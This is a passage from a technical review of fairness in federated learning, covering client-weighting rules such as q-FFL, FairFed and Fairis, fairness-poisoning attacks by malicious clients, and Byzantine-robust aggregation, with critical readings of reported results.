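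Duan and colleagues measured the effects of correcting each kind of gap alone and both together. After ordinary FedAvg training, each client sends the server its counts of right and wrong predictions by group. The server works out target rates that satisfy the chosen fairness limits with the least loss of accuracy. Clients reach these rates by sometimes replacing the model's answer with a fixed one, with probabilities that depend on the person's group.

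| Data, clients, attribute | Gap corrected | Average gap within clients | Overall gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT, 2 clients, sex | neither | .287 | .226 | 84.5% |
| | overall | .155 | .003 | 81.0% |
| | within clients | .044 | .023 | 81.0% |
| | both | .039 | .003 | 81.0% |
| Health insurance, 50 states, race | neither | .103 | .062 | 77.8% |
| | overall | .163 | .001 | 76.6% |
| | within clients | .048 | .020 | 76.5% |
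| | both | .041 | .001 | 76.4% |
| Skin images, 5 age groups, sex | neither | .421 | .198 | 75.4% |
| | overall | .241 | .048 | 74.9% |
| | within clients | .116 | .161 | 69.5% |
| | both | .113 | .056 | 69.4% |

The fairness measure differs between datasets, so gaps are comparable only within the same dataset. Correcting only the overall gap on the health insurance data nearly eliminated it but widened the average gap within states from .103 to .163, which a regulator looking only at national figures would have missed.

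On the first two datasets, correcting both gaps reduced accuracy hardly any more than correcting one, so the conflict there came from pursuing only one goal. On the skin images, improving fairness within clients lowered accuracy by about six points, whereas improving overall fairness lowered it by half a point. The loss also grew when Duan and colleagues made the clients less alike. Reducing both gaps from .30 to .05 lowered accuracy by 5.5% of its original value when every client had the same share of women, and by 8.1% when the share ranged from 10% to 90%. The method requires each person's group when it makes a prediction, and some operators may not be allowed to use that information.

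In *LoGoFair*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) also varied how unevenly the sensitive groups were split among five clients. On ENEM, a set of Brazilian exam records, a method designed to reduce the overall gap brought it down to .080 but left a gap of .163 at the worst client when the split was very uneven. When the split was nearly even, the figures were .070 and .082. Under plain FedAvg, the two gaps were close at every level of unevenness, so in this study they differed mainly when a method targeted only one of them.

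Clients may also have different or conflicting fairness goals, yet most methods correct for a single binary attribute, as Corbucci, Heilmann and Cerrato (2025) point out in *Benefits of the federation?*. *FeDa4Fair* (2026) provides datasets for testing such cases. One client's data may be skewed against one racial group and another client's against a different group. If the server corrects only the largest overall gap, its check can pass while the model is still unfair for some clients.

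It therefore makes sense to test candidate models at each client before choosing one. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) tested 50 global models at each client, drawn from a set that performed almost equally well overall. The spread of demographic disparity and accuracy among these models differed from client to client, including on census income data. Two models with similar overall performance may not be equally fair at a given hospital or bank.

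### When client data diverge

Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, report that fairness deteriorates before accuracy does as clients' data become less alike. An operator who monitors only accuracy would then notice too late. The study divided images among ten clients using Dirichlet splits with smaller and smaller $\alpha$. It defined bias as the difference in accuracy between the best and worst class of image, which does not directly measure unfairness to groups of people. To test security, the researchers made one client plant a backdoor.

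| Dataset | $\alpha$ | Accuracy | Difference between classes | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 1.0 | 90.1% | 24.5 points | 64.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 88.0% | 45.8 points | 77.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 76.5% | 29.0 points | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 72.3% | 42.6 points | 91.5% |

In runs on Fashion-MNIST without an attack, accuracy fell by only two points while the difference between classes nearly doubled. With ten equally common classes, a loss of 21 points on the worst class alone would lower average accuracy by two points and widen the difference by 21, which almost exactly matches the results. The harm may therefore be concentrated in one class, where it has little effect on the average. The same could happen to a small demographic group, but this experiment did not test that.

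The size of the effect is also uncertain. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the difference between classes on Fashion-MNIST was only 33.9 points in the runs with an attacker, and the difference had a standard deviation of 26 points over five runs. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor succeeded about 90% of the time regardless of how similar the clients were, so its success rate could not rise much further.

Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu then added a defence that reverses the change to any parameter when too few clients agree on its direction. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 0.25$, it reduced the backdoor's success from 91% to 30%, but accuracy fell from 72% to 57% and the difference between classes grew from 57 to 90 points, so the model must have recognised its worst class less than 10% of the time on average. A likely reason is that when only one or two clients hold many examples of a class, the defence treats what they have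 learned about it much as it treats an attack.

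## Weighting clients for fairness, and how the weights can be gamed

Instead of excluding a client, an operator can change how much its update counts. To improve client fairness, the server usually gives more weight to clients on which the model has a high loss. To improve group fairness, it uses a fairness score that each client measures on its own records, so a malicious client can manipulate the score.

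### Minimising the worst loss

FedAvg minimises the average loss over all training records. That makes sense if the people who later use the model resemble those who supplied the records, but Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) point out in *Agnostic Federated Learning* that they may not. In their example, the training data come mainly from owners of expensive phones, 70% of whom are technical users, while most people own other phones, and 5% of those owners are technical users.

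Their method, agnostic federated learning, prepares for the worst possible mix of clients:

$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k F_k(w).$$

$F_k(w)$ is the model's loss on client $k$, and the weights $\lambda_k$ are non-negative and add up to one. For a given model, the worst mix puts all the weight on the client with the highest loss, so the method minimises the highest client loss. During training, the server alternates between adjusting the model to lower the weighted loss and shifting weight towards clients with high losses.

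Mohri and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two clients whose inputs are all identical, so the model can learn only one number, the probability $p$ that the label is 1. The label is always 1 at client A and is 1 half the time at client B.

| Objective | $p$ | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowest average loss | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| lowest worst loss | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

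The agnostic model lowers the worst loss by 0.14 but makes worse predictions for client A. B's labels are coin tosses, so no model can get B's loss below 0.69. To reach that minimum, the agnostic model gives even odds at client A too, where it could have predicted every label. If we subtract the lowest loss each client could achieve on its own, A is worse off under ordinary training (0.29 against 0.14), and setting $p$ to 0.8 makes the two differences equal. A high loss may therefore mean that the model could fit the client better, or only that the client's labels are hard to predict.

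Small clients can also weaken the method's guarantee for new data. If the operator allows every possible mix, the guarantee depends on the size of the smallest client instead of the total number of records, so a client with 50 records makes it about as loose as if the whole federation had 50. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping similar clients and penalising mixes that are far from the clients' actual shares of the data.

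The method can also be slow. According to *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* (2021), a straightforward version needs a few hundred thousand rounds, while federations of phones typically run for 10,000 at most. The paper proposes a version of FedAvg that has the same objective and that phones could realistically run.

The server can protect demographic groups in the same way by treating each group, rather than each client, as a source of data. Mohri and colleagues call this "good-intent fairness" and say that it doesn't correct biased records. If the salaries recorded for women are unfairly low, a model that reproduces them will have a low loss for women.

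### Weighting clients by their loss

Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, let the operator choose how strongly to favour clients with high losses. Their objective, q-FFL, adapts a formula for sharing capacity in wireless networks:

$$\min_w \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k(w)^{q+1}.$$

The gradient of this sum is $\sum_k p_k F_k^q \nabla F_k$, so each client's gradient counts in proportion to its loss to the power $q$. For three clients of equal size with losses of 0.5, 1 and 2, the weights are:

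| $q$ | Loss 0.5 | Loss 1 | Loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 |
| 2 | 1/21 | 4/21 | 16/21 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

When $q = 0$, the objective is the ordinary average. As $q$ grows, the client with the highest loss gets nearly all the weight, so the objective approaches that of agnostic federated learning.

The training algorithm, q-FedAvg, works like FedAvg except that each client multiplies its update by $F_k^q$. A higher $q$ makes the objective steeper, so the server takes smaller steps. It calculates the step size from a value that the operator has to tune only once, at $q = 0$.

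Li and colleagues tested it on four datasets split into unequal clients, either naturally or by design. The first figure in each cell is for $q = 0$ and the second is for the chosen $q$.

| Dataset | Chosen $q$ | Average accuracy | Worst 10% of clients | Best 10% of clients | Variance across clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 80.8%, 79.0% | 18.8%, 31.1% | 100%, 100% | 724, 472 |
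| Vehicle (sensor readings) | 5 | 87.3%, 87.7% | 43.0%, 69.9% | 95.7%, 94.0% | 291, 48 |
| Sent140 (tweets) | 1 | 65.1%, 66.5% | 15.9%, 23.0% | 100%, 100% | 697, 509 |
| Shakespeare | 0.001 | 51.1%, 52.1% | 39.7%, 42.1% | 72.9%, 69.0% | 82, 54 |

The variance fell by 45% on average, but Vehicle accounts for much of the drop. On the other three datasets it fell by 27% to 35%. The Shakespeare result probably has little to do with the weights. At $q = 0.001$, a client with ten times the loss of another gets only 0.2% more weight, and the two variances had standard deviations of 41 and 27 over five runs.

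On Vehicle, the worst-served clients gained 27 points and average accuracy didn't fall, so there was little conflict between average accuracy and client fairness. The conflict was clearer in the comparison with agnostic federated learning on two small datasets. In one, the clients were people with and without a PhD, and in the other they were three kinds of clothing.

| Method | Adult, average | Adult, PhD | Clothing, average | Clothing, shirts |
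|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary average ($q = 0$) | 83.2% | 69.9% | 78.8% | 66.0% |
| agnostic | 82.5% | 73.0% | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| q-FFL, smaller $q$ | 82.6% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 74.2% |
| q-FFL, larger $q$ | 82.3% | 74.4% | 77.1% | 74.7% |

With the larger $q$, accuracy on shirts rose by 8.7 points, while accuracy on pullovers and T-shirts fell by 6.6 and 7.2 points. Surprisingly, q-FFL did better for the worst client than agnostic learning, which targets that client directly. Li and colleagues suspect that the agnostic objective is harder to optimise because it isn't smooth. Agnostic learning's accuracy on shirts also varied much more between runs.

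"Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning" recommends training several models with different values of $q$ and choosing among them on validation data. Letting each client pick the model that suits it best improved performance further. Giving every client equal weight, a simpler alternative, made training accuracy more even across clients than q-FFL did but test accuracy less even, possibly because the model overfitted to clients with very few records.

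Like highest-loss selection, these weights favour clients with wrong labels, and they clash with filters that discard unusual updates.

### Weighting clients by their fairness score

Equal losses across clients don't guarantee group fairness, so the server needs a score that compares groups. Let $e_k$ be the absolute EOD that client $k$ measures on its own records, from 0 (fair) to 1, and let $e$ be the global score.

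In FairFed, Ezzeldin and colleagues start from FedAvg's weights but adjust them in every round according to each client's distance from the global score:

$$\Delta_k = |e - e_k|, \qquad \bar\omega_k \leftarrow \bar\omega_k - \beta\,(\Delta_k - \bar\Delta).$$

$\bar\Delta$ is the average distance and $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. The server then rescales the weights to add up to one. To move the global model towards fairness, FairFed also relies on clients to reduce bias during their own training.

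The subtractive version of FairFed's rule above can produce negative weights, which implementations set to zero. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) gives a different version that multiplies the original weight by $\exp(-\beta\Delta_k)$, so the weight never reaches zero.

Fairis, which Trivedi and colleagues proposed in August 2026, ignores the global score and uses only the client's own:

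$$\omega_k = \frac{\eta - e_k}{\sum_j (\eta - e_j)}, \qquad \eta > 1.$$

A value of $\eta$ close to 1 penalises bias heavily, while a large value makes the weights nearly equal. Trivedi and colleagues recommend a value of at most $(K+1)/K$ for $K$ clients.

Suppose three clients of equal size have EODs of 0.85, 0.22 and 0.22, and the global score is their average, 0.43. If the scores stay the same from round to round, the weights are:

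| Rule | Biased client | Each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| FairFed ($\beta = 1$), round 1 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| FairFed, round 2 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| FairFed, round 3 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Fairis ($\eta = 1.01$), every round | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Fairis ($\eta = 1.32$), every round | 0.18 | 0.41 |

FairFed's adjustments accumulate, so a client that stays far from the global score eventually loses all its influence.

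FairFed and Fairis weight clients even more differently when the unusual client is the fair one. With EODs of 0.40, 0.40 and 0, the global score is 0.27 and the fair client is furthest from it. After one round, FairFed gives the fair client a weight of 0.24 and each biased client 0.38. Fairis gives the fair client 0.45 and each biased client 0.27.

Neither rule can help if all clients share the same bias, because every mixture of their updates will share it too. *FedFACT* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) changes how much each kind of error counts during a client's training, depending on the person's group. This can correct a bias that all clients share, and it lets the operator set separate limits for the gap within clients and the overall gap. But clients have to change how they train, whereas Fairis only requires them to report a score.

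### Attacks that target fairness

In fairness poisoning, a client tries to make the global model less fair without reducing its accuracy. *EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) proposed such an attack because earlier poisoning attacks had mainly aimed to lower accuracy. *PFATTACK* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) notes that fairness measures often reduce accuracy, so a client that cares only about accuracy has a reason to undo them.

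Gao and colleagues tested their attack on US census data with 51 clients, about half of which took part in each round. A single malicious client increased the racial gap under FairFed and a group-fairness version of q-FedAvg, even though honest clients were reducing bias locally. Accuracy went up, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have seen an improvement. Three robust aggregation rules didn't stop the attack. The attack took place in rounds 19 and 20 of 40. Gao and colleagues say that such effects often fade once the attacker stops, so a strategic attacker would usually wait until training was about to end. Saving earlier versions of the model and comparing their fairness with that of the final one would therefore help detect a late attack.

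Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, give the most detailed figures. They trained models with ten clients on five datasets and made one or two clients malicious. One of the defences was FairTrade, a method from 2024 in which clients train under a fairness constraint and search for a good balance between accuracy and fairness. These are the demographic parity gaps when the data were divided at random, averaged over ten runs:

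| Dataset | FairFed: no attack | One malicious | Two malicious | FairTrade: no attack | One malicious | Two malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | .368 | .442 | .498 | .020 | .049 | .084 |
| Law | .003 | .040 | .077 | .010 | .046 | .049 |
| Default | .106 | .125 | .213 | .005 | .016 | .090 |
| Bank | .099 | .109 | .137 | .008 | .029 | .065 |
| KDD | .149 | .190 | .197 | .001 | .010 | .014 |

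With one malicious client on Adult, the gap was .442 under FairFed and .049 under FairTrade. Most of that difference existed before the attack, and the attack more than doubled FairTrade's gap. On Bank, one malicious client raised the gap by .021 under FairTrade and by .010 under FairFed. On Law, FairTrade ended up slightly less fair than FairFed with one malicious client. These results are good evidence that fairness constraints during training reduce the gap, but weaker evidence that they protect against an attack.

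FairFed did no better than FedAvg on Adult, with or without an attack. When data are divided at random, honest clients have similar fairness scores, so FairFed has little basis for changing their weights. The comparison may also put FairFed at a disadvantage, because Kasyap and colleagues don't specify whether honest clients reduced bias locally, as FairFed requires. The gap also grew under four robust aggregation rules, by .021 to .116 with one malicious client.

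The accuracy figures also raise doubts, because every model in the random-split test on Adult scored below 73%. About 75% of the people in Adult have the same label, so a model that always predicted that label would be right about 75% of the time and have no fairness gap. Always predicting the most common label would also score higher than the models on Default, Bank and KDD. This objection doesn't apply if the reported accuracy gives both labels equal weight, but the paper doesn't describe it that way.

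Kasyap and colleagues say that their attack increased bias by "up to 90%". That figure is for FairTrade on KDD, where the gap rose from .001 to .010. They divide the increase by the gap after the attack instead of before it. Calculated the usual way, the increase is 900%, though a gap of .010 would hardly matter in practice. The 16.7% increase they report for FairFed on Adult, which Trivedi and colleagues repeat, is 20% when calculated the usual way.

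The attack was much easier to notice when Kasyap and colleagues split the Adult dataset by a personal attribute, so that clients held data on different kinds of people, because accuracy fell sharply. Under FedAvg, one malicious client raised the fairness gap from .314 to .591 and reduced accuracy from 72% to 60%. With two, the gap was .986 and accuracy was 50%. FairTrade's gap was only .085 with two malicious clients, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 58%.

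It is unclear how much of a threat one malicious client poses in general. When Kasyap and colleagues tested the EAB-FL attack under FedAvg on Adult, the gap was .371, the same as without an attack. Researchers who propose a new attack have little reason to tune an older one carefully, so this result may understate what EAB-FL can do.

### Matching the global score

FairFed has a specific weakness. If a client's score equals the global score, its distance $\Delta_k$ is zero, and the update becomes

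$$\bar\omega_k \leftarrow \bar\omega_k + \beta\bar\Delta.$$

FairFed gives more weight to a client whose fairness score matches the global score, however biased that client is, as long as some other client's score differs from the global one. The adjustments add up to zero across all clients, so the matching client's share of the total also grows. Trivedi and colleagues calculated an example with three clients of equal size, including two honest ones with EODs of .10 and .85. The third client kept matching the global score and got 55% of the weight in the first round, then 79%, 98% and finally 100%, which left the honest clients with none.

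A client doesn't have to lie to do this. It reports its true score but trains its model to have the required amount of bias. Its own score is part of the global one, though, which limits the attack. If $n_k$ is the number of records at client $k$ and client 0 is the attacker, its score can match the global score only at

$$e_0^* = \frac{\sum_{k \neq 0} n_k e_k}{\sum_{k \neq 0} n_k},$$

the average score of the honest clients, weighted by size. If they are all perfectly fair, the attacker has to be fair too.

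The attack achieved little when Trivedi and colleagues tried it with trained models. On German Credit, a set of 1,000 loan records, the attacker matched the global score and its weight rose from .342 to .349. But the honest clients reported no bias there, so the attacker had to give up most of its own, with an EOD of .145 compared with .696 when it made its model as biased as possible. On Adult and on Taiwan Credit, a set of 30,000 credit-card customers, it kept about 60% of its possible bias but did not match the global score within 16 rounds.

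Trivedi and colleagues add that an operator would not normally use a fairness rule where honest clients are already unfair, which is where the attack could do most damage. Their reasoning seems backwards, since unfair clients are the main reason to use such a rule.

### What Fairis guarantees

Trivedi and colleagues prove several properties of Fairis, and one member of the team checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. If the other clients' scores stay the same, a client's weight always falls as its EOD rises. Every client keeps some weight. A biased client can't get as much weight as it would if it were perfectly fair. A minority of colluding clients loses total weight whenever one of them becomes more biased.

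A small weight alone doesn't limit the damage, because an attacker can compensate by sending a larger update. The server therefore shortens any update longer than $C$ to length $C$. An attacker can then move the global model by at most $C$ times the attacker's weight in each round. In the experiments, this limit also shortened between 9% and 31% of honest updates, depending on the setting.

The guarantees are weaker than they may sound. One can rewrite a client's weight as

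$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{\bar e - e_k}{K\eta - \sum_j e_j},$$

where $\bar e$ is the average score. A client gets less than an equal share only if it is more biased than average. If the honest clients are very unfair, a moderately biased attacker gets more than an equal share. The promise that every client keeps some weight is also modest in practice, since a weight of .005 has almost no effect in any one round.

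This weighting depends on clients reporting their scores honestly. In the earlier example, a client with an EOD of 0.85 had a weight of 0.09. If it reported an EOD of 0 instead, its weight would be 0.39, more than either of the other clients. Trivedi and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that attackers manipulate their models but never their reports. That assumption is weak, because an attacker willing to sabotage a model would probably also lie about its score. The server needs evidence that the client computed the score correctly, which verifying the client's identity doesn't provide.

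The score also covers only one fairness measure and one attribute. A client could satisfy equal opportunity for men and women while making the model less fair by race. Even when clients report their scores honestly, the scores can miss an overall gap, since a model can be fair on each client's own records and unfair on the combined records, as with the two banks described earlier.

### Fairis under attack

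Trivedi and colleagues tested the rules with three clients, one of them malicious, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The clients shared only the first two layers of a four-layer network, so the results may differ when clients share the whole model. The table gives the attacker's weight followed by the average EOD of the honest clients' models. The Fairis-N variant multiplies each client's Fairis score by its number of records.

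| Rule | German | Taiwan | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | .395, .378 | .210, .485 | .303, .519 |
| Equal weights | .333, .420 | .333, .542 | .333, .479 |
| FairFed ($\beta = 1$) | .380, .356 | .000, .466 | .180, .499 |
| Fairis ($\eta = 1.01$) | .005, .386 | .048, .409 | .183, .510 |
| Fairis-N ($\eta = 1.01$) | .007, .384 | .007, .382 | .185, .525 |

Fairis cut the attacker's weight sharply on German and Taiwan, and by about 40% on Adult compared with FedAvg. The honest clients' fairness clearly improved only on Taiwan. On German, their EOD was slightly higher than under FedAvg, even though the attacker had almost no influence left. The paper's text reports the opposite for German, .364 under Fairis and .390 under FedAvg, so it's unclear which figures are right. On Adult, the honest clients' results were fairest under equal weights, which gave the attacker the most influence. FairFed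 removed the attacker completely on Taiwan, but the honest clients still had a higher EOD than under Fairis. Reducing the attacker's weight is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the fairness of the finished model.

The attack in that table was also easy to detect. Depending on the rule and the dataset, it changed the attacker's accuracy by 8 to 25 points compared with a run in which the same client was honest, yet fairness poisoning is supposed to leave accuracy almost unchanged. Trivedi and colleagues also tried weaker attacks. These are the attacker's weights under Fairis, followed by the change in its accuracy in points:

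| Attack strength | German | Taiwan | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | .324, 4.0 | .268, 1.2 | .343, 5.7 |
| 0.5 | .224, 6.3 | .198, 0.5 | .335, 18.3 |
| 1 | .118, 7.0 | .152, 3.8 | .336, 23.8 |
| 2 | .005, 14.5 | .048, 11.1 | .183, 20.1 |

The paper counts an attack as stealthy if it changes accuracy by no more than five points, which leaves three cases on Taiwan and one on German. At strength 0.5 on Taiwan, Fairis gave the attacker a weight of .198. The paper describes this as 41% less than an equal share, which is the right comparison for isolating the effect of the fairness score. But the attacker held relatively few records, so FedAvg would have given it only .210. An operator who replaced FedAvg with Fairis would therefore gain very little protection against this attack, and at strength 0.25 Fairis gave the attacker more weight than FedAvg did. Fairis-N might do better because it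 takes size into account, but the paper doesn't report its weights under the weaker attacks.

On Adult, the attacker got slightly more than an equal share at every strength except the highest, because the honest clients were so unfair that the attacker looked better than average. A rule that compares clients with one another, as FairFed does, could adjust for this, but an attacker can exploit the comparison. Trivedi and colleagues regard this problem as unsolved. They also say the most important experiment missing from their paper is a comparison with FairTrade.

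### Fairis without an attack

Most federations will have no attacker most of the time, so it matters how the rules perform with ordinary non-IID data. Trivedi and colleagues measured average EOD with ten clients that shared two layers and with five that shared the whole model:

| Rule | German, 10 | Taiwan, 10 | Adult, 10 | German, 5 | Taiwan, 5 | Adult, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | .144 | .426 | .209 | .098 | .161 | .209 |
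| Equal weights | .112 | .445 | .258 | .252 | .304 | .194 |
| FairFed ($\beta = 1$) | .144 | .382 | .173 | .098 | .190 | .150 |
| Fairis ($\eta = 1.01$) | .112 | .467 | .251 | .252 | .231 | .184 |
| Fairis-N ($\eta = 1.01$) | .144 | .449 | .202 | .098 | .087 | .221 |

No rule was best throughout, and with standard deviations often above .10, many of the differences could be chance. On German with ten clients, Fairis had a lower EOD than FedAvg, but equal weights gave the same result. Each client had so few records that its model fitted them perfectly and had an EOD of zero, so Fairis gave every client the same weight. The lower EOD therefore came from ignoring dataset size. With five clients on the same data, ignoring size raised the EOD from .098 to .252 and lowered accuracy from 73% to 69%.

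The perfect scores on German also show that clients should measure fairness on records they did not use for training. A model that has memorised its training records can look fair on them and still be biased against new applicants.

### Letting the server measure fairness

If the server has some trustworthy records of its own, it doesn't need to rely on the clients' reports. Wu, Curtis and Robinson (2026), in *Robust Server Defense Against Unreliable Clients in One-Shot Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, tested this approach in a setting where each client communicates with the server only once. Each client sends a substitute dataset, processed to remove bias, instead of model updates. In this study, an unreliable client is one that sends its original data uncorrected.

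The server searches for client weights in two nested steps. For any set of weights, it trains a model on the weighted data from all clients. It then tests that model on its trusted records and changes the weights to reduce both the model's loss and its unfairness. The trusted records amount to 0.5% of each client's training data, or about 17 records per client on the Law School dataset, which is used to predict who will pass the bar exam.

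Wu and colleagues compared the method with simple pooling and with two existing weighting rules. FedASL favours clients whose loss is close to the median, and FedNolowe favours those with a low loss. These are the results when three of the five clients were unreliable, with accuracy followed by the fairness gap:

| Data and measure | Simple pooling | Learned weights | FedASL | FedNolowe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
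| Law School, demographic parity | 88.6%, .313 | 84.7%, .040 | 87.9%, .495 | 88.2%, .257 |
| Law School, equal opportunity | 88.6%, .221 | 81.5%, .026 | 87.9%, .374 | 88.2%, .177 |
| Dutch census, demographic parity | 77.8%, .139 | 76.8%, .044 | 78.6%, .209 | 78.1%, .138 |

On the Law School dataset, FedASL was three points more accurate than the learned weights, but its parity gap was 12 times as large. Most clients were unreliable, so the median loss belonged to an unreliable client and FedASL gave more weight to the unreliable clients. When only one client in five was unreliable, FedASL did nearly as well as the learned weights, with a parity gap of 0.040 against 0.037.

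The abstract describes the loss of accuracy as "little". That description fits the Dutch data, where accuracy fell by about one point, but on Law School it fell by four points for demographic parity and seven for equal opportunity. The set-up made some conflict likely because reliable clients had altered their data to make it fairer and unreliable clients had not.

In one experiment, the trusted records improved fairness only when the server used them to measure it. Wu and colleagues also ran their method without the fairness penalty, so the server chose weights only to reduce the loss on those records. On Law School with three unreliable clients, the parity gap was then .313, the same as with simple pooling, and the EOD rose from .221 to .315.

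FedASL and FedNolowe were not strong competitors because they had neither trusted records nor a fairness goal. A fairer test would have included a simpler rule that used the same records, such as dropping each client whose data produce a model with a large gap. The method also assumes that trusted records resembling each client's own data are available, and a client that supplied them could bias them.

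Another weakness of the formula is that it weights each client's trusted records by that client's weight, so when the server reduces a client's weight to zero, the fairness check no longer counts the people in that client's data. Wu and colleagues also measured the final results only on the reliable clients' test records. The reported gap could therefore be small even if the gap was large for people whose hospital or bank the server had excluded.

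## Screening out malicious clients without losing unusual honest ones

Most robust aggregation rules ignore or discount updates that differ from the rest, to keep Byzantine clients from controlling the global model. An honest client with unusual data may also send such an update, so the server risks screening out the clients that fairness weighting is meant to help.

### Four robust rules

Suppose $n$ clients send updates and the server wants to tolerate up to $f$ Byzantine clients.

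The coordinate-wise median is the middle of the clients' values for each parameter, which the server computes separately. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest.

Krum compares whole updates:

1. The server calculates the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. It gives each update a score, which is the sum of its squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours.
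3. It uses the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

A variant, Multi-Krum, averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, usually $n-f$ of them.

A norm filter looks only at the length (norm) of each update. The server drops the longest ones and averages the rest.

The table compares the rules on a single parameter with seven clients. Five honest clients send 1, and two honest clients from a minority send 4. In the last column, one of the five turns malicious and sends 1,000 instead. Every robust rule is set to tolerate two Byzantine clients.

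| Rule | All seven honest | One client sends 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.86 | 144.57 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 2 |
| Krum | 1 | 1 |
| Norm filter | 1 | 1.6 |

The mean is useless under attack, while all four robust rules stay close to 2, the average of the six honest clients. But without an attack, all four return 1, ignoring the minority. The trimmed mean and the norm filter pick up some of the minority's signal only under attack, because the attacker's value then fills one of the places for rejected values. Trimming one value at each end instead of two would raise the trimmed mean without an attack to 1.6.

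Real updates have thousands or millions of parameters, and the majority never agrees exactly, so a minority seldom loses its influence this completely. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) constructs a case with trained models in which one nearly did. Six honest clients learned the logical OR of two binary inputs, and only one of them had examples of one particular input combination. Krum and the trimmed mean both treated that client as malicious. Accuracy on its data fell from 100% to 50%, while accuracy on all clients' combined data fell only to 92%. Fairness weighting could not have repaired this, because the server had already discarded the update.

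The researchers designed that dataset to make the rules fail. On census records divided among clients at random, Krum widened the accuracy gap between common and uncommon data by a median of only 0.5 points and the trimmed mean by 2 points. A third defence, a weak form of differential privacy, widened it by 52 points. But the model trained with that defence was about 76% accurate, roughly the score from always giving the most common answer, so the training had probably failed.

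### Why some error is unavoidable

Part of this problem has no solution, because the server can't always tell which clients are honest. Take the same seven updates and suppose two clients are Byzantine. If they are the two that sent 4, the honest average is 1. If they are two of the five that sent 1, the honest average is 2.2. The server sees the same seven numbers in both cases, so whatever value it chooses will be wrong by at least 0.6 in at least one of them.

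Rance and Svoboda similarly argue that the unusual client's update in their OR example could have been an attack if the task had been to learn a different function. A filter that uses only the updates has to treat the client the same way in both situations.

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) turns this kind of reasoning into a lower bound. Let $\delta$ be the share of Byzantine clients, $\zeta$ a measure of how much honest clients' gradients differ, and $\rho$ the amount of error that the definition of a robust rule allows. For some training problems and some rules that meet the definition, every training method ends at a model whose gradient is at least of the order of

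$$\sqrt{\rho\,\delta}\;\zeta.$$

The gradient would be zero at the best model, so this is an error floor that doesn't depend on the number of rounds. It doubles if honest clients become twice as different, or if there are four times as many Byzantine clients. If all honest clients have the same data, $\zeta$ is zero and the floor disappears.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) uses two honest clients to show how training can go wrong even when a rule meets the formal definition of robustness. In a simple version, their losses are $x^2/2 + x$ and $x^2/2 - x$. The average loss is $x^2/2$, so the best value of $x$ is 0. The clients' gradients are $x+1$ and $x-1$, each 1 away from their average, $x$. A rule counts as robust with constant $\kappa$ if its squared error is at most $\kappa$ times the average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean. With $\kappa = 0.25$, a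 robust rule can therefore return $x - 0.5$ every time, which makes training settle at 0.5 instead of 0.

These are worst cases, and a particular federation may do better. But differences between honest clients also reduce the number of attackers that a server can withstand. The classical theory says that training can work as long as fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, prove that the limit is lower than one half when honest clients satisfy only the following condition:

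$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla F_i - \nabla F\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2 \|\nabla F\|^2.$$

$H$ is the set of honest clients, $F_i$ is the loss of client $i$, and $F$ is the average loss over $H$. $G$ covers disagreements that remain even at the best model, and $B$ covers those that grow with the average gradient. Earlier theory left out the disagreements covered by $B$, which occur even in ordinary linear regression. The paper also proves a lower bound on the error of any algorithm and gives a robust form of gradient descent whose error matches that bound.

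An operator can still reduce the avoidable part of the error by averaging updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule, as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) propose in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. Suppose the server splits the seven clients in the example into three pairs and a group of one, and the two minority clients land in different pairs. The group averages are 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 1, and their median is 1.75, close to the true average of 1.86. But one attacker now spoils a whole group, so with four groups the server can tolerate only one attacker instead of two or three. The method's error bound still grows with the share of attackers and the differences between honest clients.

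Another technique, nearest-neighbour mixing, replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) cites a result that this makes most robust rules optimal in worst-case error when clients' data differ. A minority can still have no influence on the result, however. If each of the seven clients' updates becomes the average of the five nearest, counting its own, the majority's values stay at 1 and the minority's fall to 2.2, so the median is still 1. Mixing is also hard to combine with privacy protection, because the server has to work out which updates are close to one another.

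### Norm filters and fairness weighting

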